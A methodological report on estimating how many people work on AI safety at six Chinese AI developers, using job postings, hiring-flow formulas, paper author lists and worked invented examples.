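# Estimating how many people work on safety at Chinese AI developers

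## What is being counted, and who counts as safety staff

Chinese AI developers publish almost nothing about how many of their employees work on keeping models from doing harm, so outsiders estimate the number from job postings, the author lists of papers, survey answers, company filings and press reports. Every estimate depends on who counts as safety staff. This is harder to decide for China than for the United States, because the Chinese word for "safety" covers several occupations and Chinese regulation creates safety jobs that American companies hardly need.

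This report covers the six notable developers selected in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. Four are fairly independent startups. DeepSeek, backed by the investment firm High-Flyer, had fewer than 200 employees in February 2025 and had added only about 100 by July 2026, according to The Strategist's *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) sells mainly to businesses and state bodies and already had more than 800 staff by mid-2025. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has just over 300 employees, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI hiring boom belies a struggling job market* (2026). MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue from consumer products such as Talkie, a companion app, and Hailuo, a video generator.

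The other two are research teams inside very large companies. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, has a team that develops its Qwen models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up its Seed team in 2023 to build the models behind its chatbot, Doubao.

Outsiders want the number partly as a sign of a company's priorities. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a safety pledge in December 2024, but a company can sign a pledge without spending much money. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, judged that no Chinese signatory of an earlier international pledge, made at a summit in Seoul, had fulfilled it, though they found compliance patchy elsewhere too. A payroll is somewhat better evidence than a signature because salaries have to be paid every month. Organisations that grade AI companies on safety want the number for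 a similar reason, and Z.ai has answered survey questions of this kind.

The number is also relevant to policy debates. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, saw growing concern about extreme risks among Chinese scientists and officials, but noted that universities were producing most of the safety research and leading companies relatively little. How much other governments can expect Chinese developers to help prevent accidents depends partly on whether the companies have since caught up. Their safety work also matters to users abroad. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, expect the worldwide adoption of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to affect AI safety and governance outside China.

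### One word for several occupations

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers in the field usually use "safety" for work on accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" for work on attackers. A Chinese job title seldom shows which one the employer means.

China's official rules for chatbots have two English titles because *anquan* can mean either "security" or "safety". The regulators' own English title, as listed by the State Administration for Market Regulation, is *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). CSET's translators chose "safety" because they judged that the drafters were concerned mainly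 with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate sabotage. Sheehan lists a still wider range of meanings, including extreme risks, the cybersecurity of models and "content security for sensitive political topics". The 2026 round of official *anquan* tests, described in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, has categories ranging from coding models to smartphones.

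Job adverts show what this does to a count. The clearest Chinese-language examples come from employers outside the six:

- Zoom's *Information Security (SC)* is a vacancy for an "AI 安全工程师", an AI *anquan* engineer. The work is to strengthen the company's security infrastructure, which is network and information security.
- Randstad, a recruitment agency, advertised an "AI安全" engineering post in Hong Kong for a client it did not name. The engineer would build defences for language models and apply reinforcement learning and similar methods that adjust a model's behaviour. That is much closer to alignment, meaning the effort to make a model behave as its makers intend.
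- RealAI (2025), a company that grew out of Tsinghua University, names 人工智能安全, "AI *anquan*", as one of its two fields, beside large-model applications for particular industries. One line of its advert for a computer-vision engineer puts algorithm and data security together with content moderation (内容审核).

The problem remains in English translation. ByteDance's job posting *Large Model Application Algorithm Research Scientist* uses "Content Security" in the heading and "Content Safety" in the team description. The job is on a moderation team that protects users of ByteDance's international products from harmful material, but the research project is mostly capability work on teaching models to reason better, with a long discussion of reward design and training stability.

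Some security jobs involve building the abilities that safety researchers worry about. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a listing for people who want socially useful work, filed a MiniMax vacancy for an "AI Security Researcher" under "AI safety & policy". According to the board's summary, the researcher would study vulnerability discovery and penetration testing and turn expert knowledge into model capabilities. The Strategist found a comparable DeepSeek listing, a "Cybersecurity Special Project" for engineers who can write exploit code and train agents to find software flaws. Neither job belongs in a count of safety staff unless other evidence shows a protective purpose.

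Some jobs with "security" in the title are safety jobs, though, so a count should not exclude them all. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, for example, is on the company's Preparedness team, which works to measure and reduce severe risks from its models. Jobs have to be classified by their duties, or as "unknown" if the advert doesn't give any.

### Three tiers of safety work

Safety staff are people whose main job falls in one of three tiers. The tiers differ in what the employee is trying to prevent.

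| Tier | What the work is meant to prevent | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Content compliance | Output that breaks Chinese law or political rules | Filtering training data, labelling and moderating content, updating keyword lists and test questions, handling complaints, preparing regulatory filings |
| Product safeguards | Misuse of a released model | Training the model to refuse harmful requests, finding and closing jailbreaks (prompts that get round its restrictions), building classifiers that block dangerous inputs or outputs |
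| Frontier safety research | Severe harm from advanced models, including loss of human control | Testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check) |

ByteDance has vacancies that fit the two technical tiers quite well. Its Trust & Safety department is hiring for an "AI Content Red Team" to attack the company's generative products with jailbreaks and evasions, report the failures and check the fixes. This work counts as product safeguards, even though the department has a background in moderation. ByteDance is also seeking researchers for "Seed Model–Alignment & Preparedness" to test for dangerous capabilities, reduce deception in agents and monitor models through their chains of thought and internal representations. Most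 of that is frontier safety research, but the same advert includes automated red teaming against jailbreaks. One employee could therefore easily work in both tiers, and should be counted in the one that takes up more of their time.

Ordinary post-training staff fall outside all three categories. Post-training is the stage after a model's initial training, when engineers teach it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Many of them call this work "alignment" because they are aligning the model with what users want. An engineer who does it to improve the product is not safety staff, but one whose main task is refusal training belongs under product safeguards, and one who mainly works on, for instance, preventing a model from deceiving its supervisors belongs under frontier safety research. Reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task, concerns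 both product engineers and safety researchers, so an engineer who occasionally fixes it is still classified by their main job.

Evaluation staff also need to be classified by what they test. People who measure a model's skill at mathematics or coding are not counted. People who run the test questions for a regulatory filing do content compliance, and people who test whether a model could help to build a weapon do frontier safety research. One job on ByteDance's data team is harder to classify because the company wants someone to design safety evaluations and analyse "failure modes" but does not name the harms. Product safeguards is a reasonable default for this job, with a note that the classification is uncertain.

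The three tiers exclude information security staff who protect the company's own data, models and computer systems. The team that secures ByteDance's language-model business does some of this work, since it is responsible for protecting data and model assets and building confidential computing systems. It also works on attacks against models and agents, which is close to product safeguards. The exclusion is debatable, because someone who steals a model can use it to do harm. The practical reason for it is that every large technology company employs such staff, and including them would make the count rise with the size of the company's computer systems.

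### Why Chinese rules create compliance jobs

According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, a company must complete a filing (备案) with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it can legally launch a model in China. The national standard on generative AI, in force since November 2025, supports that filing process. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft the standard.

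An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks. Eight fall under content that violates "core socialist values", a category that begins with subversion of state power and also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. The rest concern discrimination, commercial violations, the rights of individuals and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. Much of the list, apart from the political part, would be familiar to a content moderator in California. The China Media Project examined sample questions, sold as a supplement to the standard, that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

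The State Administration for Market Regulation specifies some of the labour needed to turn the list into a working system. The suggested assessment method includes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. Staff must also maintain two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. For an assessment, people check the model's replies to at least 1,000 questions by hand, and at least 90% of the replies must be free of all 31 risks. At least one reviewer must approve every item of safety training data, and the reviewer cannot be the person who labelled it.

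Providers must also appoint monitoring staff (监看人员), who follow national policy and analyse complaints. The standard sets no fixed number of them but requires enough to match the scale of the service. A company with a very popular chatbot therefore needs more content compliance staff than one with a few business customers, regardless of either company's views on severe risks from advanced AI.

American developers also employ moderators, lawyers and policy specialists, and some of their tasks overlap with those of Chinese content-compliance staff. But American developers do not have to pass a regulator's political-content test before launching a chatbot, so they have no close equivalent of the staff who write the test questions, maintain the keyword lists and prepare the filing. Counting content-compliance staff at a Chinese company but only safety researchers at an American one would make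 the Chinese company look more safety-minded than it is.

Compliance work is also a poor guide to staffing in the other tiers. Providers must check their models for hidden backdoors and watch for malicious inputs, which falls mostly under product safeguards. But the 31 risks do not explicitly include loss of control, deception by a model or help with biological weapons, so a company could meet the standard with nobody in frontier safety research. The rules don't support a reliable estimate of compliance staff either, because CSET considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while companies compete intensely and replace their models quickly.

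### People, titles and working time

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time. Two people at half time make one FTE, and so do five people who each give one day a week.

The choice of measure matters because job titles often don't reflect who does safety work. Suppose a startup has no safety team, but 20 of its post-training engineers each spend one day in ten on refusal training. Counting people with safety titles, or people whose main job is safety, gives zero, even though the company devotes two FTE to product safeguards. It is just as easy to overcount by including people like the ByteDance reasoning researcher whose team has "safety" in its name.

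Full-time equivalents (FTE) measure effort better than headcount does, but outsiders can rarely see how employees divide their time. Public evidence usually supports only a count of people whose main job is safety. That count tends to be too low for companies where researchers share safety work informally, as may well happen at some of the smaller Chinese laboratories. Anyone who converts a headcount into FTE has to assume what share of their time people spend on safety, and should publish that assumption with the result.

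The number of safety staff can depend heavily on the definition, as an invented example shows. A Chinese developer with 400 employees has a "Large Model *Anquan* Department" of 40 people. Of these, 28 work in content compliance: 15 label and review training data, 7 monitor the service and handle complaints, 4 maintain the keyword library and test questions, and 2 prepare filings. Another 9 work on refusal training, classifiers and red teaming. The remaining 3 test for dangerous capabilities and study interpretability.

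Counting all three tiers, the company has 40 safety staff, or 10% of its workforce. Without content compliance it has 12, or 3%. Counting only frontier safety research, it has 3, or less than 1%. All three figures are correct, and a journalist, a rating organisation and a critic of Chinese AI policy could each quote a different one in good faith.

Counting full-time equivalents (FTE) instead of people changes the figures again. If each of the three frontier researchers spends one day a week on ordinary model evaluation, their tier has 2.4 FTE. If ten post-training engineers in another department spend one day a week on refusal training, they add 2 FTE to the nine safeguards staff. The two technical tiers then total 13.4 FTE, compared with a headcount of 12.

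### What to fix before counting

The estimate starts with the tiers, because in the example they change the answer by a factor of 13. Counting each tier separately and then adding them up is safer than starting from a total, because readers who are given only a total can't subtract a tier from it.

The choice of legal entity needs as much care, especially for ByteDance and Alibaba. Counting only Seed would miss the AI Content Red Team, which belongs to Trust & Safety, while counting all of ByteDance would include moderators of ordinary videos whose work has nothing to do with AI models. TikTok's "Content Security" job advert is nearly the same as its parent's, so a counter could include one team twice. The Seed alignment advert quotes American salary terms, so the counter also has to decide whether staff abroad belong in a "Chinese" total. Alibaba's cloud company took part in drafting the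 national standard, so some compliance work may be done outside the Qwen team. Any percentage has to use the total workforce within the same boundary as the safety count.

The dates of the figures matter because these companies are growing quickly. DeepSeek announced in June 2026 that it would at least double every department, and in September it opened 150 engineering positions (Liu, *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers*). A hypothetical team of six safety researchers would be 3% of a company of 200 but 1% of a company of 600. Combining a team list from one year with a workforce figure from the next can therefore create a false trend in the safety share.

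The last choice is whether to count contractors, who may do labelling and moderation, and interns, who may be doctoral students doing research. If the 15 labellers and reviewers in the invented department work for an outside firm, excluding contractors cuts the broadest count from 40 to 25. If one of the three frontier researchers is an intern, excluding interns cuts the narrowest count from 3 to 2. Somebody else could check a figure such as "11 employees in product safeguards and frontier safety research at the named company, excluding its parent, on 1 June 2026, with one intern and all contractors left out".

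## Counting from job postings

Job postings are usually the easiest evidence to collect, because companies describe the work publicly to attract applicants. But postings show who a company hopes to hire, not who already works there. Estimating current staff from them takes several assumptions, which can change the answer by a factor of ten.

### Epoch AI's two studies

Wu and colleagues collected their 1,604 postings from the six companies' careers sites in a single snapshot on 23 June 2026. Only 47 were from DeepSeek. One of the researchers and the language model Claude Opus 4.8 did the translations. The team used the postings to work out which chips the companies use, what products they plan and whom they sell to.

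In the study, campus postings, which are for students and recent graduates, made up nearly 20% of the Chinese companies' open engineering roles. The companies also asked for only 1.6 years of experience on average, against 5.5 years at American laboratories. The 1.6 figure depends on how adverts with no stated requirement are treated. According to one of the study's notes, they count as zero years; according to another, they are left out unless they are campus postings. Among adverts with an explicit figure, the gap narrows to 3.4 years against 5.5. These findings affect a safety count because they mean that a fair part of the hiring goes through general graduate programmes, where an outsider can't see which team a new employee will join.

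The study's appendix marks each of the six companies "yes" or "none" in eight areas, from coding agents to wearable hardware, and links to sample adverts. Safety isn't one of the areas, so the study doesn't establish whether the companies were advertising any safety jobs, or how many. A safety row in the same format would have shown only whether such adverts existed. The study does show that an outsider can collect all six companies' adverts on one date, and it gives a total for DeepSeek that a safety count could be compared with. Anyone with the saved text could add a safety category.

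An earlier Epoch AI study, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), sorted the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind by function. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it also compared each function's share with its share a year earlier. Sales and related jobs, for example, had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles. The same comparison would work for safety jobs at a Chinese company, provided the categories stay the same between the two dates.

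Denain and Hutcheson also warn against reading such shares as shares of staff. A team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. One "Research Engineer" listing might lead to ten hires, one or none. They found that some kinds of work hardly appear in adverts. xAI had 27 open roles for people who label or produce training data, while the other three had no dedicated labelling roles, probably because they outsource the work or recruit for it less visibly. A Chinese developer could also outsource the labelling and review that content compliance requires.

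### Collecting and coding the adverts

The counter should save every posting on the company's own careers site on one day, with its full text, job code, publication date, city, department and legal employer. Job boards are a poor substitute because their dates are unreliable. One board marks ByteDance's *Research Scientist, Responsible AI* as closed, while another lists what looks like the same vacancy, titled *Research Scientist*, as nine hours old. DeepSeek's own site prints a publication date (发布日期) on each advert. Its advert for a software test engineer, *测试开发工程师(北京/杭州)* (2026), is dated 18 March 2026, but the department field contains only "DeepSeek", so the counter has to classify the job from its title and duties.

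The next step is to remove duplicates, and job codes alone are not enough to identify them. ByteDance's *Model Safety Analyst* vacancy in Singapore (code A256669) is on a team called AI Data and Safety. Another Singapore vacancy (code A251628) has nearly the same duties but is on the "Seed Global Data Team", and a third ByteDance advert asks for almost identical qualifications. These could be three jobs, or one job advertised three times under changing team names, so the estimate should carry forward a range of one to three. Adverts that list several cities raise a similar problem, which Wu and colleagues solved in their map of locations by dividing each posting equally among its cities.

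Someone then has to read the duties in Chinese. Useful search terms include 安全 (*anquan*), 对齐 (alignment), 红队 (red team), 越狱 (jailbreak), 内容审核 (content moderation) and 备案 (regulatory filing), but a search alone produces false hits and misses general engineering adverts that include a safety duty among others. At DeepSeek, one person can read all 47 postings in an afternoon. At ByteDance or Alibaba, reading every hit plus a random sample of the rest is more practical. If 600 adverts contain none of the terms, and a random sample of 100 of them includes one safety job, the search has probably missed about six.

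After reading an advert, the coder assigns it to one of the three tiers, to "not safety staff" or to "unknown". Ideally the table below would include examples from all six companies, but a web search in late 2026 found clear safety adverts only from ByteDance. The search found none from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai and did not cover Alibaba. The table therefore includes vacancies at DeepSeek and MiniMax that someone using a keyword search could easily mistake for safety jobs. It also includes three adverts that are hard to categorise: ByteDance's *Research Scientist Graduate (Security-Flow)* (2026) and *Model Safety Policy Project Intern (Seed-Global Data)*, and a vacancy for a specialist in content-safety judgments at its subsidiary TikTok.

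| Advert | Duties that decide the code | Code |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Alignment & Preparedness researcher | Testing for dangerous capabilities, training agents not to deceive, monitoring their reasoning | Frontier safety research |
| ByteDance, Model Safety Analyst | Evaluating and red-teaming Seed's models, refining safety policy | Product safeguards |
| ByteDance, Security-Flow graduate researcher | Securing language models and the applications built on them | Product safeguards, outside Seed |
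| ByteDance, Model Safety Policy intern | Refining safety evaluations, supporting safety training | Product safeguards, intern |
| ByteDance, Responsible AI researcher | Making models and agents "more reliable, safe, and trustworthy" | Safety staff, tier unknown |
| TikTok, content-safety specialist | Writing prompts for models that assess risky content | Content compliance at most, outside Seed |
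| MiniMax, AI Security Researcher, as summarised by Effective Altruism | Building benchmarks and data for vulnerability discovery and penetration testing | Not safety staff |
| DeepSeek, Code Agent Data Engineer, as described by The Strategist | Writing exploits, training agents to find software flaws | Not safety staff |
| DeepSeek, test engineer | Testing the app and website before release | Not safety staff |

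Some of these codes are debatable. The Model Safety Analyst's team does evaluation, red teaming, safety training and policy research, and it also ensures "compliance with global and regional standards". Product safeguards seems the best code because most of the duties concern testing models, though a reader who gave most weight to the compliance phrase might choose content compliance. ByteDance also warns applicants that they may see hate speech, violence and material about self-harm or child safety, which suggests that the job concerns ordinary misuse more than severe risks. The company prefers a degree in a field such as policy, law or philosophy and treats coding skill as optional, so someone who counted only machine-learning researchers would miss the job.

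The Responsible AI advert is too vague to classify. The people hired could study loss of control or work on stopping a chatbot from giving bad medical advice. The TikTok advert makes the job sound more like alignment work than it is. The company wants prompts that "align model outputs with human judgment standards", but the model's task is to help moderate content, so a strict counter could leave the job out. The code for the MiniMax job is based on an AI-generated summary of the advert and should stay provisional until someone has read the original. Part of that job is applying the findings to operational security, and the original might show that this is a larger part than it appears from the summary.

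The ByteDance adverts don't add up to a number of open safety posts. They come from different dates, and at least one has closed.

Finally, a second reader should code the same adverts without seeing the first reader's choices. The percentage of agreement can overstate how well the readers agree on which jobs are safety jobs, since most adverts at any developer obviously have nothing to do with safety. Suppose there are 50 adverts. Both readers mark the same six as safety jobs, each marks two more that the other rejects, and neither marks the remaining 40. They agree on 92% of the adverts but on only six of the ten that either marked. If they can't settle the other four by discussion, the count is "between 6 and 10".

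### From open postings to people

Postings measure a flow, the people a company is trying to hire, while the estimate concerns a stock, the people it employs. The conversion between them needs five quantities:

- V, the number of safety postings open on the chosen date
- k, the average number of people hired per posting
- g, the team's yearly growth as a share of its present size
- s, the share of the team that leaves each year
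- d, the average time a posting stays open, in years

Call the number of safety staff H. Over a year the team loses sH people and grows by gH, so it has to hire (g + s)H. The postings give a second expression for the same hiring. If V postings are open at any moment and each stays open for d years, then V/d postings close every year, and they bring in kV/d people. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for H gives:

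**H = kV / ((g + s)d)**

A hypothetical company that always has six safety postings open, each for three months and each leading to one hire, fills 24 safety posts a year. If the team is doubling yearly (g = 1.0) and 15% of its members leave each year (s = 0.15), it hires 1.15 people a year for every person already there. Dividing 24 by 1.15 gives about 21 safety staff.

The same six postings can give very different answers:

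| Case | V | k | g | s | d | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the posts go unfilled and adverts stay up longer | 6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 5 months | 6 |
| The case above | 6 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 3 months | 21 |
| Slower growth and quick hiring | 6 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 2 months | 60 |

All of these inputs are plausible for a Chinese AI startup, so six postings alone could mean a team of 6 or a team of 60. Uncertainty about which postings count as safety jobs widens the range further. If V is 10 instead of 6, the middle case rises from 21 to 35.

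Growth is the input with the most public evidence, at least for DeepSeek. *DeepSeek on hiring spree* (Xu, 2026) reports that the company plans to double every department but mentions no deadline. Doubling in one year would mean g = 1.0, and doubling in two would mean g of about 0.41. The company's past growth was slower than a one-year doubling. The Strategist's workforce figures, which rise from just under 200 to about 300 in 17 months, imply growth of about 33% a year. If the starting figure was instead 160, which Liu says DeepSeek's founder gave in early 2025, growth was more than 50% a year. With g = 0.33 and the other inputs as in the middle case, six postings imply 50 people instead of 21.

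A company-wide hiring plan may also include no safety jobs. *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (Tao, 2026) reports that none of DeepSeek's 150 September vacancies was for AI research. The jobs were in server-side development and in the computing systems that run AI agents. Using company-wide growth to estimate a safety team's growth assumes that the team grows at the same rate as the rest of the company.

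A smaller problem arises when a team grows fast, because the formula treats a year's hiring as a multiple of the team's present size. If the team grows continuously and its vacancies grow with it, g should be replaced by the natural logarithm of 1 + g. For a doubling, that is 0.69, and the estimate rises from 21 to 28.

A single snapshot of a company's job postings overstates how long they typically stay open, because it catches too many long-lived adverts. Suppose a company puts up a new advert every month and takes it down a month later, and keeps one other advert up all year. A visitor on any given day sees two adverts, whose average lifetime is six and a half months, but the average over all 13 adverts from that year is less than two months. Using the visitor's figure for d would give an estimate less than a third of the team's real size. Saving the site every week for several months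 and averaging the lifetimes of all the adverts that appear gives a better figure.

### Testing the formula on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's total workforce is roughly known, so we can test the formula on the whole company. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) reported 17 postings in March. With the middle-case inputs, the formula gives 59 employees for those 17 postings, 163 for the 47 postings in June, and 522 for the 150 positions in September. DeepSeek had about 300 employees in July. It may have grown a good deal by September, but its workforce certainly didn't increase ninefold in six months.

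The formula works poorly here because it assumes steady hiring, and DeepSeek recruits in bursts. Even the June count depends on whether positions or postings are counted. Xu reports 33 open positions in the week when Wu and colleagues counted 47 postings, perhaps because some positions had more than one posting.

When the total workforce is known, a simple proportion avoids much of this trouble. If k, g, s and d are the same for safety jobs as for other jobs at the company, they cancel out, and the safety share of staff equals the safety share of postings. With an invented count of two safety adverts among DeepSeek's 47, the share would be 4%, or about 13 people in a company of 300. This is probably the better method for a startup with a published headcount, since it replaces four guesses with one assumption. But a company that has just decided to build up a neglected safety team will advertise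 far more safety jobs than its existing staff would suggest, so the assumption would fail and the estimate would be too high.

### Adverts that distort the count

The conversion can fail badly for a new team. A single notice from ByteDance Seed advertises posts for ten researchers in Alignment & Preparedness, so V is 1 and k is 10. With the other inputs of the middle case, the formula gives a team of 35. But ByteDance had only just created the team, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). It may have started with a few people from elsewhere in Seed, or with almost nobody. The ten posts are a target for future hiring, so they can't be used to estimate present staff. Some of them may also fall outside a count of staff in China, since AsiaOne lists the locations as Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California.

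Campus notices can cover even more people. ByteDance Seed's *Foundation Model Campus Recruitment* is open to everyone who graduates between September 2026 and August 2027, and some people hired through it could do safety work. The counter can't assign these hires to a tier and should list the notice separately.

Adverts that are always online cause the opposite error. MiniMax accepts internship applications all year round, so its notice would be online even if the company wanted no interns. V should exclude adverts like this. If one of the six postings in the invented case were always online, excluding it would lower the estimate from 21 to 17.

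Other vacancies never lead to a hire. A job board can mark a vacancy as closed because the company hired someone or because it stopped looking, and the advert looks the same in both cases. If only half the vacancies lead to a hire, the estimate halves.

Hiring by referral leads to undercounting because the job may never be posted. Suppose the invented company finds 40% of its safety staff through employees' friends and former classmates. Its adverts then account for only 60% of its hires, and the estimate of 21 should be 35. Someone who checks only a company's careers page could also miss jobs announced on social media. The head of DeepSeek's agent team announced the September positions on X, as Liu reported, and Seed advertised its ten safety posts on WeChat.

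At the two large companies, some of the relevant adverts come from other parts of the group. The Security-Flow vacancy is in ByteDance's Flow organisation, whose safety and security team protects language models and their applications in the company's global products. The careers site lists the Model Safety Analyst job under "Global Operations", although the job is to test Seed's models. Wu and colleagues had the same problem with sales jobs and left Seed and Qwen out of their comparison because the parent companies might make the sales decisions. Denain and Hutcheson learned little about Google DeepMind's sales because Google's existing sales force handles them.

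These errors don't reliably cancel out. The count will be too low for a startup that hires mostly through personal contacts and too high for one that leaves old adverts online.

### When a company has no safety adverts

When V is zero, the formula gives zero staff whatever the other inputs are. That conclusion is too strong, because a stable team of five might not need to hire anyone for a year.

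A rough probability calculation can show how strongly a lack of safety postings counts against a safety team of a given size. Suppose none of DeepSeek's 47 June postings is for a safety job. If 3% of the company's vacancies are normally for safety staff, the chance of finding none in 47 is 0.97^47, or about 24%. If the normal share is 1%, the chance is 62%. It falls to about 5% only when the normal share reaches 6%, which would correspond to about 18 people in a company of 300. Finding no safety postings would therefore be some evidence against a safety team of 20 or more at DeepSeek, but hardly any against a team of five.

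Finding no safety jobs is stronger evidence of a low share when postings are collected repeatedly. If safety jobs made up a normal share of 3%, the same reader would have about a 0.3% chance of finding none among 188 different postings spread over a year. The calculation still assumes that DeepSeek advertises safety jobs as openly as other jobs and describes them well enough for a reader to recognise them.

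That last assumption is doubtful at companies without a separate safety team. The Paper, a state-backed newspaper cited by AsiaOne, called Seed the first frontier AI laboratory in China to set up a standalone safety and alignment department. If so, the safety staff at the other five companies work in teams with other names, and the companies may recruit them through adverts for post-training or data engineers. A search for safety titles at Moonshot or Z.ai would then find nothing, even if several of their engineers spent most of their time on refusal training.

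## Counting from the author lists of papers

Unlike job adverts, research papers list people who have already done the work. Author lists can therefore give a minimum headcount, provided the authors were employees and still are. Comparing two lists from different years can also give a rough estimate of how many safety researchers appear on neither.

This method works only for counting people in product safeguards and frontier safety research. People who maintain keyword lists or prepare regulatory filings rarely publish papers about that work, so a company with a large compliance department could have no employees listed on safety papers.

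### Choosing and finding the papers

Anyone counting safety papers needs a written definition of one, because researchers define the term differently. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects, and excludes misuse. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), includes both accidents and large-scale misuse. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by Concordia AI, which follows Chinese safety work, also includes watermarking and deepfake detection, but only counts papers about frontier models. A paper on keeping a chatbot from helping to make chemical weapons would probably count under the last two definitions but not the first.

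For an estimate of safety staff, a paper should count if its main question belongs to one of the two technical tiers, and whoever is counting should record which tier. Papers on human feedback are the hardest to classify. They were the largest category in the IAPS study, with 31 of its 80 papers, and Delaney and colleagues note that training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also makes models more helpful. Excluding this category leaves 49 papers. At a Chinese developer, including it could mean counting much of the ordinary post-training team as safety staff.

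Most of the papers are on arXiv, a server where machine-learning researchers post their work, often before peer review. The counter searches the first pages of papers from the chosen period for every form of the company's name that its researchers use. An Alibaba researcher might write "Qwen Team", "Tongyi Lab" or "Alibaba Group", and older Z.ai papers say "Zhipu AI". The counter then searches the titles and abstracts of these papers for terms such as "jailbreak", "refusal", "deception", "interpretability" and "oversight", and a person reads the abstracts of the papers that match.

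Delaney and colleagues used a similar procedure for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search arXiv for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. After reading the titles and abstracts, they assigned each paper to the category that fitted best. Besides the human-feedback papers, they found 19 on interpretability, 10 on robustness and 9 on safety evaluations.

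Search errors can also change a count. An earlier version of the study left out relevant papers because of a fault in the code. The study's summary page, IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, lists 61 papers, apparently the uncorrected figure. The corrected count is 31% higher and may still be too low. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, commented under Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, that the dataset missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work from the period.

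The first-author rule would probably miss even more at a Chinese company whose interns are doctoral students, because a student who leads a paper may list only a university. Collecting every paper with at least one company author is safer. Whoever is counting can test the search on safety papers already known from researchers' homepages. If the search finds only seven out of ten, the full list is probably missing about 30% of the papers.

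### Separating employees from interns and partners

Each author of each paper gets one row in a table, with their affiliations and any footnote. A footnote about work done during an internship identifies that author as an intern. A company email address is weaker evidence of an author's status, since interns may have one too. Someone who lists both a university and a company, with no footnote, could be an intern, a part-time professor or an employee finishing a doctorate, and should stay marked "unknown" until a homepage or a later paper shows which.

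The counter then works out what share of each employee's recent papers concerns safety. Company-wide model reports should be left out of this calculation, because they would add the same few non-safety papers to almost everybody's record. Here is an invented jailbreak paper with 12 authors:

| Authors | People | Safety papers out of all recent papers | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who publish mainly on safety | 4 | 2 of 2, 3 of 4, 4 of 6, 3 of 5 | 3.0 |
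| Employees who publish mainly on other subjects | 2 | 1 of 4, 1 of 10 | 0.35 |
| Head of the laboratory | 1 | 2 of 40 | 0.05 |
| Interns who list the company | 2 | Listed separately | – |
| University partners | 3 | Left out | – |

The strict count is 4 and includes only employees whose papers are mostly about safety. The loose count is 9 and includes everyone who lists the company as an affiliation. The shares add up to 3.4, which is a very rough estimate of full-time equivalents, because an engineer can spend a year building a safety classifier without publishing anything, and a share based on two papers could change a lot with a third. For a whole year of papers, the counter applies the same rules but includes each person only once.

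Where researchers are based can matter as much as who employs them. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI named ByteDance's Responsible AI team as one of 11 key research groups. Concordia looked at each paper's last two or three authors, who had probably guided the research. A group qualified if at least one of these "anchor" authors had at least three frontier safety papers. ByteDance's team had published on watermarking and on unlearning, which means making a model forget something it has learned, but the researchers who did this work were based in the United States. The listing therefore supports a loose count of at least one senior safety researcher at ByteDance worldwide in May 2024, and a strict count of zero in China.

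### Names that share a spelling

Different Chinese names can look the same in pinyin, the standard way to write Chinese in Roman letters. For example, 王静, 王晶 and 王京 all become "Jing Wang" on an English-language paper. A program that matches spellings may count these three people as one. It may also count one person as two if she publishes as "Jing Wang" one year and "J. Wang" the next.

The largest published study of a Chinese developer's authors probably suffers from such mergers. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of DeepSeek's authors using OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, where they found profiles for 211 of 223 people. The profiles listed current American affiliations for 15 of them, including Boston Children's Hospital and the drug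 maker Otsuka. Staff there have no obvious reason to write reports on DeepSeek's models, and OpenAlex had more likely combined the records of people with the same name. The study also describes an author who signed as "Y. Q. Wang" as having studied in Mainz and never worked in China, a match that is doubtful for the same reason.

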